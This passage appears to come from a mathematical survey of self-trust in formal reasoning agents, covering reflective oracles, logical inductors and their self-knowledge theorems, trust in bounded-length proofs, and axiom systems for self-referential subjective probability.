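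Recent work uses such oracles for agents that predict themselves. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. A program can approximate this agent ever more closely but cannot determine how close the approximation is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves a related existence result for a predictor that considers all programs that might describe its universe, including programs for universes that contain agents using the same predictor. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continues this work. These results concern predictions, so they do not give an agent a reason to accept what its theory proves.

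### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a computable method by requiring coherence only in the limit. On each day n, its agent gives every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), while a slow process lists more and more theorems of T. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, contrasts such an agent with programs that cooperate if they find a certain proof within a fixed budget. Those programs treat a statement they have almost proved like one they have no reason to believe.

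The definition of a logical inductor treats probabilities as prices. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and on day n anyone may buy or sell it for Pₙ(φ). Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. Once the proof appears, a trader who buys one share a day makes 50 cents on each, so its total gains have no limit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems listed so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader can exploit if its strategy for day n can be computed in time polynomial in n.

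Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by combining all such traders into a single trader and, each day, choosing prices at which its trades make no profit. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Continuity plays the same role as open intervals in Christiano's proof, since it prevents traders from reacting to the exact difference between a price of 0.3 and a price just below it.

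Each price converges to a limit P∞(φ), because if it kept rising above some level and falling below a lower one, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. P∞ is coherent over T, but no program can compute it. The prices on a particular day need not be coherent.

The most useful property for self-trust is that a logical inductor learns to predict theorems before it can prove them. If a program can write down the theorems φ₁, φ₂, ... quickly, however long their proofs are, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1. If the price of φₙ on day n kept dropping below, say, 99 cents, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the proof and collect the profit.

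### What a logical inductor knows about itself

The prices are computable, so T can eventually prove or refute any statement about the price of a sentence on a given day. The inductor learns to predict these statements like any others. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the resulting self-knowledge theorem. A program supplies a sentence φₙ, bounds aₙ and bₙ, and a margin δₙ > 0 for each day, with the margins shrinking to zero. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that

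- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the interval from aₙ − δₙ to bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The theorem does not apply when the price is within δₙ of a bound, so the liar sentence does not contradict it. Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.3". If the price on day n is clearly below 30 cents, χₙ is true, and a trader can buy a share that will pay $1. If the price is clearly above 30 cents, χₙ is false, and a trader can profit by selling. So Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.3. Each χₙ is true or false depending on tiny differences in price that the inductor cannot predict.

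Logical inductors also trust their future probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, roughly, that if an inductor on day n conditions on its probability for φₙ being greater than p on a later day f(n), it assigns φₙ a probability of at least about p. The error again shrinks to zero as n grows. A sharp version of this theorem would fail for a sentence equivalent to "on day f(n) my probability for this sentence will be at most 0.3", because the sentence is false if that probability is greater than 0.3. The theorem therefore gives only partial weight to future probabilities barely above p.

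Today's probability is also close to the probability the inductor expects to have later. Philosophers call the exact version of this requirement Reflection. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) reports that defenders of Reflection argue that bookmakers can exploit anyone who violates it, while critics reply that this argument assumes people are certain of their own probabilities. For logical inductors, approximate versions of both Reflection and this kind of introspection follow from the rule against exploitation.

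### Trusting proofs up to a given length

Self-trust about prices doesn't settle the original question of whether the agent trusts proofs in T. For a logical inductor, that depends on whether the claim limits the length of the proof. Let T be sound, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most f(n) symbols | approaches 1 as n grows |
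| If φₙ has a proof with at most f(n) symbols, then φₙ | approaches 1 as n grows |
| T is consistent | has a limit strictly between 0 and 1 |
| Sound(φ), for any φ that T does not prove | has a limit strictly between 0 and 1 |

Each claim in the first two rows is a theorem of T for every n, because T can check all candidate proofs of the given length. That check may take longer than the age of the universe, but the claim is short, so the inductor learns to believe it in time.

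The consistency of T is different because T does not prove it. Suppose its price approached zero. A trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but collect more and more shares. Since T never refutes its own consistency, every share might still pay $1, so the possible gains would be unlimited. The same strategy applied to "T is inconsistent" prevents the price of consistency from approaching $1, because T never proves its own consistency.

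This argument applies to every sentence that T neither proves nor refutes. By Löb's theorem, T proves Sound(φ) only if it proves φ, and a sound T never refutes Sound(φ). This gives the last row of the table.

The inductor grows confident that T has no proof of a contradiction within any length one can name, but never that T has none at all. No computable method can avoid this in general. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no such method can be coherent in the limit and also approach certainty about every true sentence of the form "for every x, ...". The inductor can adopt "T is consistent" as a new axiom by conditioning on it. It then becomes a logical inductor for the stronger theory, but is again uncertain whether that theory is consistent.

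Weaver's machine would benefit from the second row. Suppose it is a logical inductor and its assistant reports a proof of A with at most f(n) symbols. The machine already gives a very low probability to "A has such a proof, but A is false". Unless the machine considered such a proof too unlikely beforehand, the report makes A highly probable without the machine having to read the proof. Because the machine accepts A only as highly probable, its designers would have to change the licence to permit the action when A is probable enough.

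The main drawback is that these theorems guarantee nothing about the prices on any particular day. If every price on day 23 were changed to zero, the sequence would still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical, with poor bounds on how quickly the prices improve. A logical inductor also comes to believe any false theorems of its theory. If T is PA + "PA is inconsistent", the probability it assigns to PA proving a contradiction approaches 1. Yet for any computable f, the probability it assigns on day n to no such proof having f(n) or fewer symbols also approaches 1 as n grows.

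### Axioms for subjective probability

Cezary Cieśliński, Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb approach the subject in the way that logicians approach truth, by giving axioms that the agent itself can use. In *Axioms for typefree subjective probability*, the language has a symbol Pr that applies to all sentences, including those containing Pr. Their basic system, RKf, contains arithmetic and the theory of the rational numbers. Its main principles are:

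- a mathematical sentence without Pr has probability 1 if and only if it is true;
- Pr(φ ∨ ψ) = Pr(φ) + Pr(ψ) − Pr(φ ∧ ψ);
- Pr(¬φ) = 1 − Pr(φ);
- from a theorem φ, infer Pr(φ) = 1.

There is no axiom Pr(φ) = 1 → φ, since together with the last rule it would give Montague's contradiction. The probabilistic form of positive introspection is

Pr(φ) = 1 → Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1.

Adding it as an axiom makes RKf inconsistent:

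1. λ ↔ Pr(λ) ≠ 1, by the diagonal lemma.
2. Pr(Pr(λ) = 1 → ¬λ) = 1, from line 1 by the last rule.
3. If Pr(Pr(λ) = 1) = 1, then Pr(¬λ) = 1, from line 2.
4. If Pr(λ) = 1, then Pr(¬λ) = 1, by positive introspection and line 3.
5. Pr(λ) ≠ 1, since λ and ¬λ cannot both have probability 1.
6. λ, from lines 1 and 5.
7. Pr(λ) = 1, by the last rule, which contradicts line 5.

Line 7 applies the rule to a sentence that depends on positive introspection, so the agent must believe the axiom as well as satisfy it. The proof therefore does not rule out an agent that satisfies positive introspection without believing it. Negative introspection also leads to a contradiction when added as an axiom. But one can consistently add the converse of positive introspection, which states that if the agent is certain that it is certain of φ, then it is certain of φ. The consistency proof uses a model in which every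 sentence has probability 0, ½ or 1.

Weaver's agent proves that all its theorems are assertible, but no consistent agent that reasons in RKf or an extension of it can prove the corresponding claim that everything it proves has probability 1. Suppose such an agent could prove □φ → Pr(φ) = 1 for every φ, and let ρ be a sentence equivalent to ¬(□ρ → Pr(ρ) = 1).

1. ¬ρ, because the agent proves the conditional that ρ denies.
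2. Pr(¬ρ) = 1, by the last rule, so Pr(ρ) = 0.
3. ¬□ρ, because □ρ would imply Pr(ρ) = 1.

Line 3 states that the agent does not prove ρ, and by Löb's theorem no consistent agent can prove this about any sentence. Weaver's agent avoids this problem because it allows a sentence and its negation to both be assertible, whereas their probabilities must add up to 1. It is an open question whether an agent could instead prove that φ has probability 1 on the supposition that φ is provable.

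In *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, Campbell-Moore (2015) instead allows some probabilities to be ranges rather than single numbers. She adapts Kripke's staged construction of truth to models in which each world has a probability distribution over worlds. A statement such as "φ has probability greater than 0.3" becomes true at a world once the worlds where φ is already true have a total probability above 0.3 under that world's distribution. Most sentences eventually get an exact probability, but the agent's probability for some paradoxical sentences remains a range.

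Positive introspection remains possible in this setting if it is stated with a truth predicate. Campbell-Moore changes the principle's antecedent from "φ has probability at least r" to "it is true that φ has probability at least r". The paradoxical instances are then harmless, because their antecedents are never true.

The agent loses any opinion about the sentence W, "you assign this a probability below 30%". The construction could make W true only after settling that W's probability was below 0.3, and false only after settling that it was not. It can settle neither before it settles W itself, so the range for W runs from 0 to 1, and the agent is not even certain of W ∨ ¬W. Christiano's agent, by contrast, gives W probability 0.3 and is unsure only of an infinitely small difference.
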